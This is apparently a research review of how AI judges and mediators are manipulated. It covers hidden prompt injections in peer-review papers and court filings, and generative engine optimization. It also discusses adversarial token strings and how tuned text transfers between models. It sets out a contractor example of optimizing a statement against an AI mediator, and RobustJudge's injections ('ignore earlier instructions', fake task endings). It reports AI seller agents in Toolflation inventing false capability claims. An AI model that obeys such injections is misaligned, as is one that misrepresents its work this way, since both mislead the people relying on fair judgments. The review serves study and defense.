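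For *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had read the PDF and followed the hidden instructions. People checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

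The organizers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. The organizers rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the instruction or rewriting the output.

That shows that hidden instructions can change what a model writes in real use, but getting a model to include a phrase is different from getting it to raise a score. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the ICML instruction more than 80% of the time. A hidden line asking for a positive review almost never got GPT-5.4 to give a paper an 8. The tests may not have used the same models, but the difference suggests that a model can refuse an obvious request for a better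 verdict and still follow an instruction that looks harmless. A contractor might therefore do better with a hidden line asking the mediator to begin its summary with the signed quote than with one demanding the full $10,000, though nobody in these studies tested this.

Authors had a stronger motive to hide instructions at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems wrote most of each paper, because AI reviewers did the first round of scoring. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that an automated scan found two papers containing instructions aimed at the reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

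This is weak evidence that the attempts failed. The conference accepted only 48 papers, so two papers picked at random would both have been rejected about two times in three. The organizers also don't report whether the hidden text raised the two papers' scores. The scan may have missed other attempts, so two is a minimum.

### Résumés

Job applicants can use the same trick, since screening software also extracts text from files. But an applicant who hides a command in a résumé and gets an interview doesn't know whether the command helped, because they might have gotten the interview anyway. A controlled test would run many applicants' résumés through the same screening model, with and without the hidden command, and compare the scores.

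The peer-review results are only a rough guide to what such a test would show. A résumé is a page or two long, so a hidden line makes up more of what the model reads and may be more effective. A screener that checks for specific qualifications may be harder to influence than a reviewer that gives one overall rating. The evidence is better for visible rewriting, which helped résumés reach the shortlist in Xu and colleagues' hiring simulation.

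### The Connecticut plaintiff

On August 6, 2026, Judge Walter Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned a plaintiff for using hidden instructions. The plaintiff was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that this appears to be the first U.S. decision to sanction such an attack on a court.

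The chief clerk had refused the plaintiff's request for a default, a ruling against a party that hasn't responded in time. According to extracts from the decision quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the plaintiff filed a new motion on July 24 with tiny white text under the heading and at the end. The text told any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to work toward undoing the clerk's refusal.

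The court caught this without software. It noticed that the filings had more white space than the plaintiff's earlier ones, according to an order quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026). Bush and Gray add that the judge was reading the docket on paper at the time. After the court ordered the plaintiff to explain, the plaintiff hid more text in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video.

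The plaintiff said the first message was an audit to find out whether the court was using AI to review filings, and that the later ones were jokes. The judge didn't find this explanation credible. In an email to Koebler, the plaintiff argued that the instruction was harmless, because either no AI read it or an AI did and the audit succeeded. But an AI that read the instruction might also have sided with the plaintiff. An honest auditor could have asked for a harmless marker instead, as ICML did.

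The plaintiff's hidden text had no effect because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's view that the attempt itself was wrong. The judge compared the text to a private message to the court, which the other side can't see or answer. The sanction was mild. The plaintiff may continue the case but must file on paper, which removes the text layer that hidden text depends on. The judge allowed parties to keep using AI to prepare filings, provided they check what it produces.

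### The Brazilian lawyers

The Connecticut judge used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling and cited it. A labor court in Parauapebas, Pará, had issued the ruling on May 12, 2026, in an employment claim worth about R$842,500. Two lawyers had put white text in the claimant's petition instructing AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

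That wording suits an AI working for the defendant better than one working for the judge, since the defendant is the party who contests a petition. But the defendant never responded, and the claimant won part of the claim by default. The judge held that the offense was complete once the lawyers had filed the text, whether or not any AI obeyed it. According to Sagin, who quotes the ruling at length, the judge considered the lack of actual harm when setting the fine at 10% of the claim, half the legal maximum. The lawyers had to pay about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), and their client paid nothing.

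Accounts conflict on how the hidden text was discovered. Sagin says the judge noticed oddities in the document and revealed the text by changing its color. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* says the court's AI tool, Galileu, found it, but also quotes a law professor's post saying the judge did. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, which relies on a machine translation of the ruling, says Galileu detected the text while the judge was using it to review the petition. If so, this would be a real case of an AI tool exposing a hidden command instead of obeying it. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden text and others missed it.

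More Brazilian cases followed. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026) reported in September that two Supreme Court justices had voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. The lawyer admitted to the tactic and blamed anguish. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) says Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in the case of a client accused over the January 8 attacks. *Indicacao no 61 2026 Inteligencia Artificial no Poder Judiciario* (2026), from IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, describes such commands as increasingly common, but it bases this partly on press coverage, which tends to grow after a first scandal.

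There is no evidence that a hidden instruction changed a decision in any of these cases. The trick may still work in court, because an instruction that worked without anyone noticing would not have led to a sanction. An AI mediator lacks the protection that the Connecticut court had, since the model reads every submission by design. The homeowner could expose a hidden line in the contractor's quote by pasting the PDF's text into an editor, but only if the platform shares the original file.

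## What does the contest for AI recommendations show about tuned text?

Businesses already compete on a large scale to be recommended by language models. When someone asks ChatGPT for a good home internet provider, it searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and names a few companies, often with links. A recommendation can bring in customers, so website owners rewrite their pages to make AI tools more likely to cite or recommend them. This practice is called generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization, the older practice of trying to rank higher in Google's results.

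A page can gain by being among the pages that the search step passes to the model, or by having text that the model judges more favorably. The contractor needs only the second, because the mediator reads both statements anyway. The most useful GEO experiments for a disputant are therefore those that keep the set of pages fixed and change only the text.

### The first experiments

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and ran the first large test of it. They collected 10,000 questions and set 1,000 aside for testing. For each test question, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer with citations, using the text of Google's top five results. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a model rewrite it in nine ways, and measured how much more visible each rewrite made the page in the answer.

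Their main measure of visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to early sentences:

visibility = Σ [words in s × e^(−pos(s) ÷ N)] ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers every sentence s that cites the page, pos(s) is the sentence's place in the answer, and N is the number of sentences in the answer. The researchers rescaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, a plain word count gives each cited page 25, while this measure gives the first page 35 and the last about 17.

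An unedited page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations from credible sources raised the score to 27.2, adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and making the text more fluent raised it to 24.7. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

Visibility does not measure approval, however. A mediator could spend half its reasoning on the contractor's statement and still reject it. The best edits also added material. In one published example, an edit added a claim of a 70% increase over a decade to a passage about robots in the workplace. The method did not check whether such additions were true. The fluency edit, which comes closest to changing only presentation, did nearly as well as the statistics edit.

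In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama 2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. The model almost never recommended a $199 machine. They then used gradient search to find a string of mostly meaningless tokens, which they called a strategic text sequence, and added it to that machine's description. After 100 search steps, the machine was the top recommendation, and the model described it as relatively inexpensive.

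The researchers had kept the products in the same order while searching for the string. When they shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. For a second machine, which usually ranked second without the string, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list at every step of the search produced much more reliable strings.

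### Later tests with competitors

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) re-tested most of the 2023 edits on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering three kinds of product recommendation and three kinds of question answering. One of these, debate, is the closest to a dispute because it uses controversial questions and snippets that argue for both sides. The researchers measured how many places a document moved up or down in the order the model cited its sources, rather than counting words.

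The table compares their results for GPT-4o mini with the visibility scores from 2023.

| Edit | Visibility in 2023 (unedited: 19.3) | Places gained, retail products | Places gained, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +0.06 | −0.19 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | −0.07 | −0.80 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +0.06 | +0.32 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
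| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Put the document first in the prompt, unedited | – | +2.77 | +1.54 |

Only three of the 54 combinations of edit and subject tested had a statistically significant benefit. Two came from adding a summary at the top of a product description, and one came from applying all the edits at once. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit helped significantly, and every edit lowered the average rank of retail products. Moving a document to the first position helped far more than any rewrite.

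Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 study mainly to the measure, since a model can write more about a source without citing it earlier. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) fits that explanation. It used the 2023 measure with more recent models and still found a gain from fluency, from 18.0 to 20.8 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. So polishing the contractor's statement may get it more attention in the mediator's reasoning without changing the figure.

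Both projects also let competitors use the same edits. In *C-SEO Bench*, the average gain per edited document fell steadily toward zero as more documents received the same edit. This is partly arithmetic. If all ten products have the edit, one can move up only if another moves down, so the average gain must be zero even if the edit still works. A product without the edit might still lose its place. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, once most pages had edits, a page with a single kind of edit was less visible than an unedited page had been before any pages were edited.

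Fixed recipes may be a weak form of tuning. *E-GEO* (2025) tested 15 handwritten recipes on product listings, and ten had no effect or made things worse, according to Martinez's survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). A program that repeatedly revised its rewriting instructions based on the results beat all 15. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also reports that rules learned from an engine's preferences outperform earlier methods. This matches the peer-review experiments, in which feedback from the judge helped more than any standard rewrite.

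### Getting onto the reading list

In live AI search tools, much of the contest takes place before the model judges any page. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They then sent the same questions to ChatGPT's model through its programming interface, which shows the pages each search returned. All 22,315 links that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. It typically looked at 26 pages and cited three.

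When the researchers compared pages from the same website, the search results explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. Much of the standard advice to website owners also found no support in this comparison. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations than pages without one, but only because popular websites use such blocks more often. Within a single website, the blocks made no significant difference.

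The pages ChatGPT reads also change from one run to the next. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions to two versions of ChatGPT 20 times each. More than 40% of the pages that came up for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

Editing a page can even make it drop off the list. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) simulates the whole process, from searching 171,003 documents to writing the answer. Martinez reports that rewriting only the main text of pages in this simulation reduced their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. A rewrite can therefore persuade a model that reads it and still reduce the page's citations overall, a risk that a disputant doesn't face.

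At the other extreme, a page with no competition can win without any skill. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, citing an invented contest. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says this was enough to make ChatGPT and Google's AI repeat the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic. The same could happen in a dispute on any point that only one side addresses. If the contractor writes that the homeowner agreed to a later finishing date and the homeowner's statement doesn't mention dates, the mediator has only one account to work with.

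### Repeating the question back to the judge

Using words from the question makes a page easier to find. Chen and Koudas found that pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions were cited more often, and this was the only property that passed all their tests. Whether the same words also raise a model's rating of a text is a separate question, which researchers have tested on models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. These models read every passage they rate, as a mediator does.

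*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that adding the query or its keywords to a passage fooled search software much more often than it fooled language-model judges. However, GPT-4o was often more vulnerable than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to sentences inserted into a passage, so stronger judges were not always safer.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, added either the query or an instruction addressed to the judge to passages, in each of eight languages. They then measured how often two open models rated the passages as more relevant than human assessors had.

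| Text added to the passage | GPT-OSS-20B rated too high | Qwen3-32B rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 26% |
| The query, in English | 27% | 38% |
| The query, range over eight languages | 25–31% | 30–38% |
| An instruction, in English | 69% | 54% |
| An instruction, range over eight languages | 18–69% | 31–62% |

(In the text of the paper, the rates for unaltered passages are slightly lower, at 19% and 23%, which would make the effects slightly larger.)

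The instruction had a much stronger effect in English, but GPT-OSS mostly ignored it in Irish, Swahili and Thai. The query had a smaller effect that varied less between languages. When a language model filtered out injected text before the judging, it caught the instructions in any language but usually left the query in place, because a passage that mentions the query looks normal. When the researchers told the filter to look for the query, it removed nearly every exact copy but often missed rephrased ones.

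The contractor can legitimately use the mediator's own terms. A statement that opens with the amount owed and the reasons for it answers the question the mediator has to decide. The results suggest that this could help a little with a weak model even when the rest of the statement is no better, though rating relevance is much simpler than deciding a settlement figure.

### What one sentence is worth

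Once a page is among the sources a model reads, its position, name and wording can affect the outcome. *What Gets Cited* (2026) tested this with 252,000 trials in which one of six models read two sources and cited one first. Relevance to the question and position in the prompt mattered most. Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources to ChatGPT's model in different orders, and it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model did not favor either position. Among pages that ChatGPT's search had ranked equally, shorter ones were more likely to be cited, which again suggests that padding a statement is unlikely to help.

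Brand names also affected the recommendations. The researchers gave the models product profiles and told them that the brand names had been assigned at random. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A national building firm might therefore do better or worse than an unknown contractor before an AI judge, even on identical facts. An operator could reduce this risk by replacing the parties' names with neutral labels.

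Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how wording affects a model's product choices, expressed as a change in price. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase is the sentence's price-equivalent. If a sentence has a price-equivalent of 13%, the model is indifferent on average between a $100 product without it and a $113 product with it. The researchers alternated the order of the products and which one carried the sentence.

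The table shows price-equivalents for headphones. In the last column, one product's description said 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said 1 out of 10 returns it.

| Model | Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | Only a few left in stock | "Keep it" against "returns it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
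| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

The last column matters most for a dispute, because it compares two framings of the same fact and each side chooses its own. The contractor could write that 95% of the tiles are level, and the homeowner that 5% are not. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the positive version, while the framing made no difference to Llama and Jev. These figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Claude Sonnet favored the expert's recommendation at equal prices but stopped choosing it after a small price increase.

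The researchers also had a model rewrite one product description 12 times without changing its facts or claims. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% for the weakest version to 8.0% for the strongest, a difference of about $7 on a $130 product. This is the most direct estimate here of the monetary value of truthful rewording, but it comes from one pair of products and one older model. Choosing between headphones is also very different from judging photos of uneven tiles.

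The format of the input can matter as much as the wording. When the researchers gave Jev the same product information as structured data instead of text, the price-equivalent of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. A disputant can't choose, and may not know, the format in which the platform passes a statement to the model.

### When AI agents write the sales pitch

A party that asks a chatbot to help it win may get false claims it didn't ask for. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, ten for each site. An AI agent acting as the seller wrote each tool's description, and two other AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose tools by reading the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every task, so they knew which ones worked. They told the sellers only that their goal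 was to be chosen more often, and let them revise their descriptions over many rounds.

Sellers running on all five models tested began to claim features that their tools mostly didn't deliver. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still found tools that worked. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied their most successful rivals until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Their final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the evidence the sellers had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Buyers then resorted to picking tools by their place in the list. Their success rate on Amazon tasks dropped from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random.

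The contractor who tells a chatbot only to get the highest possible figure gives it much the same instruction. A dispute has safeguards this market lacked, since the mediator also sees the contract and photos and the homeowner can object. But if both parties' chatbots inflate their accounts of something neither side documented, such as what they agreed by phone about the delay, the mediator has no good way to tell which account is closer to the truth.

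## Does text tuned on one model work on another?

The contractor can ask a chatbot to play the mediator a hundred times, but the platform's own model will probably read the statement only once. Tuning the statement on the chatbot therefore helps only if the changes that sway it also sway a model the contractor has never queried. In experiments, the gains from reframing a text usually carried over in part to a second model, while gains from odd strings carried over much less reliably. The studies also differ in other ways, so the kind of tuning may not fully explain this gap.

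The table compares the universal phrases that Raina and colleagues found by word-by-word search, BITE's style edits, and adversarial repackaging, which rewrites a paper's framing in response to AI reviews. The phrases are four words long, and the judges score from 1 to 5. Repackaged papers get scores from 1 to 10. "Share kept" is the gain on the second model divided by the gain on the model used for tuning.

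| Tuned text | Tuned on | Gain there | Tested on | Gain on second model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase for summaries, overall quality | FlanT5-xl | +1.01 | Llama 2 7B | +0.70 | 69% |
| | | | Mistral 7B | −0.09 | none |
| | | | GPT-3.5 | −0.24 | none |
| Phrase for chat replies, overall quality | FlanT5-xl | +1.70 | Llama 2 7B | +0.77 | 45% |
| | | | Mistral 7B | +0.04 | 2% |
| | | | GPT-3.5 | −0.21 | none |
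| BITE's edited answers | Each of five judges | Successful attacks only | The other four | Low success rates | Low |
| Repackaged papers | Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.07 | 47% |
| | | | GPT-5 mini | +0.53 | 23% |
| Repackaged papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.20 | Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.93 | 161% |
| | | | GPT-5 mini | +0.67 | 56% |
| Repackaged papers | GPT-5 mini | +0.80 | Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.93 | 116% |
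| | | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.13 | 16% |

The phrase experiments used models that are long out of date, so those rows show how transfer can fail but are weak evidence about today's judges. The repackaging results are newer but probably come from a small sample. Every transfer gain that Yang, Sha and colleagues report is a multiple of one-fifteenth of a point, which suggests an average over 15 papers or fewer. With so few papers, a gain of 0.13 could easily be chance.

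Phrases transferred best when the judges rated how well a chat reply continued the conversation. Mistral's average score rose from 2.01 to 3.27, and GPT-3.5's probably rose from 3.02 to 4.32. The paper prints the same continuity scores for GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-xl, apparently by mistake. The scores probably belong to GPT-3.5, because they are all multiples of 1/48, as averages of whole-number grades on the 48 test dialogues would be, and only GPT-3.5 gave whole-number grades. FlanT5-xl's gain on continuity is therefore unknown, although an earlier table in this report lists it as 3.02 to 4.32.

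All of these phrases target judges that score one text at a time. The weaker phrases for pairwise judges had at best a mild effect on the other models.

### Tuning too closely to the proxy

More tuning on a proxy can reduce the gain on the real judge. The next table shows average scores for chat replies as the search on FlanT5-xl added words to the phrase.

| Words in the phrase | FlanT5-xl (proxy) | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
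|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 2.62 | 3.14 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 3.37 | 3.13 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 3.40 | 3.61 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 3.09 | 2.36 | 1.61 |

The score from the proxy, FlanT5-xl, rose with every word added to the phrase. GPT-3.5's score rose by about a point with three words, then fell below its starting level with the fourth. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases start to fit the peculiarities of FlanT5-xl. An attacker who checked only the proxy's scores would have submitted the four-word phrase.

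The contractor can guard against this by also testing the text on a second chatbot, from a different company, that isn't used in the tuning. If ten rounds of revision raise the first chatbot's average figure but leave the second's unchanged, the later rounds have probably fitted the text to the first chatbot's quirks.

### A different prompt

The contractor doesn't know the mediator's template either. To test the effect of a different template, Yang, Sha and colleagues took papers tuned under ICLR's reviewing guidelines and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score them under those of NeurIPS and ICML. The gain was 1.20 points under ICLR's guidelines, 0.60 under NeurIPS's and 0.53 under ICML's. ICLR's scale runs from 1 to 10 and the other two from 1 to 6, so the gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of the range. Repackaging therefore kept 80% to 90% of its effect under the other guidelines, although the three conferences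 ask reviewers to look for much the same merits.

BITE was more sensitive to the prompt. When Yang, Hooi and colleagues had the judge pick one of three paraphrased prompts at random at each step, BITE's average gain fell from 3.11 to 1.77 points. The changing prompts also made BITE's feedback noisier during the search, so this isn't a pure test of transfer.

### Why the two newer studies seem to disagree

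Yang, Hooi and colleagues conclude that BITE's attacks are specific to each judge and don't transfer readily, but Yang, Sha and colleagues conclude that their own attacks transfer effectively. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set up their tests and measured the results.

BITE's five judges came from five companies, so every transfer was between companies. In the repackaging study, the two transfers between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gains, averaging +1.50. The four transfers between Claude models and GPT-5 mini averaged +0.57, about 40% of the +1.42 average when the same model was used for tuning and reviewing.

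The two studies also count success differently. BITE's transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on one judge that also succeed on another, whereas the repackaging study reports the average change in score. Suppose ten rewritten texts succeed on one judge, and a second judge grades three of them one point higher and the other seven the same as before. The repackaging study would report an average gain of 0.3 points, and BITE would report a transfer rate of 30%.

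BITE's comparison also starts from an inflated baseline. The success rate on the original judge is 100% by definition because the test includes only successful attacks. Each attack's final answer is the highest-scoring of up to 26 versions, so some were selected because of a lucky grade and might not beat the original answer if the same judge graded them again. Some of the drop from 100% on other judges is therefore noise. The repackaging study has less of this problem because its reviewers scored more consistently and it averaged three reviews per version.

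In this study, the same model edited the papers and reviewed them during tuning, which makes the transfer results harder to interpret. Papers tuned on GPT-5 mini gained an average of 0.62 points across the three reviewers, about half as much as papers tuned on either Claude model. GPT-5 mini may have been a poor stand-in for the other reviewers, or it may have been a weaker editor. A reviewer may also favor its own prose, which would raise the gains when the same model tuned and scored a paper and make transfer look worse than it is. BITE avoids this problem because one small Gemini model made all the edits.

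### Quirks and shared preferences

A natural explanation for the table is that some tuning exploits one model's quirks, while other tuning exploits preferences that most models share. BITE used both kinds. All five of its judges gave higher scores for length and italics, but filling an answer with special characters could raise its score with Gemini and lower it with o3-mini.

JudgeDeceiver, the gradient search by Shi and colleagues, comes closest to exploiting a pure quirk of the model. Yang, Hooi and colleagues ran it directly on three small models. After 600 steps, it scored 1.0 on Llama 3 8B and 2.0 on Qwen3 8B. It scored zero on a DeepSeek-R1 model that reasons before answering, while BITE scored 2.0 on that model in 25 rounds. JudgeDeceiver probably failed there because its string targets the first words of the reply, and a reasoning model's reply starts with its reasoning. A string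 tuned on a proxy that answers immediately would probably have the same problem with a mediator that reasons first.

But many models can also share the same quirks. Li, Wu and Liu compared an earlier fixed set of strings with strings drawn from each judge's own predictions. The fixed set flipped 54% to 72% of rejections, while the strings drawn from the judge's own predictions flipped more than 90% on most tests. The judges were open models answering a yes-or-no question, so the result may not apply to a mediator that proposes a sum.

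Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Qwen3 235B was hard to fool with attacks tuned on other judges, but attacks tuned on it worked comparatively well elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest judge to fool. Yang, Hooi and colleagues suspect that models trained on Qwen's output inherit its preferences. Another possibility is that an edit strong enough to sway a resistant judge will sway most others, but the repackaging results don't support that as a general rule, because GPT-5 mini was also resistant and papers tuned on it transferred poorly.

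An experiment to separate quirks from differences in method would have to tune the same texts in both ways, with odd strings and with honest rewrites. One model would write all the edits, and each method would get the same number of queries to the same proxy. The proxy would then grade every final text again, to correct for lucky scores during the search, and several judges not used in the tuning would grade them too. If odd strings lost a larger share of their gain than honest rewrites on nearly every new judge, that would support the quirk explanation. If the shares were similar, the present gap between the studies would mostly reflect their methods.

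An easier test would reuse BITE's data to compare how well edits transfer between those that all the judges rated favorably and those they disagreed about.

### How closely do judges agree?

When a party uses a proxy model to pick the best of several drafts, the gain is proportional to the correlation between the proxy's scores and the mediator's. In the paper-laundering study, the two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 across different papers. The correlation can be much lower across versions of one text, such as the 0.27 between GPT-5's scores and reference scores.

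A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its agreement with another judge. Yang, Sha and colleagues report that each of their three AI reviewers had a correlation of about 0.6 with human scores on 64 conference papers. Two reviewers with that correlation could have any correlation with each other from −0.28 to 1, so one could be a bad proxy for the other even if both were good reviewers.

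How closely two judges agree on ordinary texts may not predict whether a phrase tuned on one will work on the other. Before any attack, FlanT5-xl's average scores for 16 summarizing systems had a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-3.5's and 0.38 with Llama 2's. Yet a phrase tuned on FlanT5-xl raised Llama 2's scores and lowered GPT-3.5's. This is only a hint, because the comparison covers just 16 systems and leaving out one very weak one cuts the correlation with GPT-3.5 to 0.31.

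The repackaging table gives a rough estimate of a proxy's correlation with the judge for rewriting. Tuning on the judge itself is like using a proxy with a correlation of one, so the share of that gain another proxy achieves can stand in for its correlation. Papers tuned on Claude Sonnet 4 gained 1.07 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged them, 89% of the 1.20 points gained by papers tuned on Sonnet 4.5 itself. The share averaged 87% between the two Claude models and 50% between models from different companies, where it ranged from 11% to 84%.

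In the invoice example, choosing the best of ten drafts would gain the contractor about $804 at a correlation of 0.87 and $462 at 0.50. These estimates are probably high, because part of the gain came from rewriting in general, and that part would carry over even if the two models ranked drafts quite differently.

A contractor who doesn't know which model the platform runs could average the figures of several chatbots. If every pair of models, including the mediator, has the same correlation r, the average of k proxies has this correlation with the mediator:

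r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.50, using three chatbots raises the correlation to 0.61 and the expected gain from ten drafts to about $566. Using ten raises them only to 0.67 and $623. The correlation can't exceed √r, which is 0.71 here, because averaging doesn't remove preferences that the chatbots share with each other but not with the mediator. If r is only 0.27, three chatbots gain about $348 instead of $249. Adding a second or third model from a different company therefore increases the gain more than adding a tenth, especially if the models' errors are less alike than this formula assumes.

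## Do better judges and detectors stop tuned submissions?

A mediation platform's operator can respond to tuning by choosing a model that is harder to manipulate, rewording the prompt template, screening submissions, or using several models instead of one. These measures all work better against injected commands and odd strings than against an honest statement that a chatbot has polished.

### Which attacks survived in RobustJudge

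The broadest comparison of attacks and defenses is RobustJudge, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* to test 15 attacks and eight defenses on 13 models. For each task, they paired a deliberately poor answer with a good reference answer and applied the attack to the poor one. In pointwise scoring, an attack succeeded if it raised the poor answer's score by more than any change in the answer's measured quality. In pairwise comparison, it succeeded if the judge failed to pick the reference.

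The strongest attack was handwritten and combined several prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and a fake ending to the task. On machine translations it ranked first against all four judges, succeeding 94.6% of the time in pointwise scoring and 51.1% in pairwise comparison. The strings found by gradient search or word-by-word search did not, on average, raise any judge's score once the researchers allowed for changes in quality. These searches had small budgets and often ran on a different model from the judge, so the result is consistent with odd strings transferring poorly between models.

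The 94.6% figure sounds worse than it is because any rise in the score counts as a success, however small. An attack can also succeed without changing the score if the added text lowers the automatic measure of quality. The pairwise figure includes mistakes that the judge would have made anyway.

Averaged over three attacks, pairwise judges failed 70% to 74% of the time on summaries of text and code, but 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that clear standards of correctness leave less room for manipulation. A fair price for uneven tiling has no such standard, so the failure rate there may be closer to the rate for summaries.

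### The template and the model

Changing the template can matter as much as changing the model. One attack inserts a fake completed answer so that the judge may treat its task as finished. Against Mistral-7B, it succeeded 37.5% of the time under a plain template and 96.3% under the template from Arena-Hard. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 6.7% of the time under the plain template, 0% under Arena-Hard's, and 73.3% under a template from Google. An operator therefore can't rely on tests of a different model to choose a safe template.

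The researchers also built a template by swapping one component at a time and keeping whatever resisted that attack best. The template has the judge write its own answer first and explain itself before choosing, and it cut the fake-completion rate on Mistral to 14.2%. On OpenChat, the model they had tuned it on, its average failure rate across three attacks was 6.1%, against 2.1% for Arena-Hard's template, although they say theirs consistently beat the existing templates.

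No type of model consistently resisted the attacks. Across seven attacks, the scores GPT-5 gave rose 82.8% of the time, but by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average. For the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 92.1% and 2.6 points. Simply telling it to ignore the context raised its scores by 8.6 points.

The researchers also tested a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, which scores texts from 0 to 10. Handwritten injections barely moved the score of one flawed answer, and a search guided by the returned scores gave no stable gain. They then added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the answer. As the text grew longer, the overall score swung between about 4 and 8. On the more advanced version of the service, it fell to about 1 at some lengths before reaching 8 at 2,000 characters. These results come from a single answer, and a party who could submit only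 once would have to guess which length would raise the score.

### What the defenses cost honest parties

RobustJudge tested eight defenses on machine translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without any defense (66% in the baseline for the last row). The first three defenses block suspicious texts, and for these the last column gives the share of honest texts they let through. For the others, it gives how much of the judge's normal scoring of honest texts they preserved.

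| Defense | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest texts accepted or scoring preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
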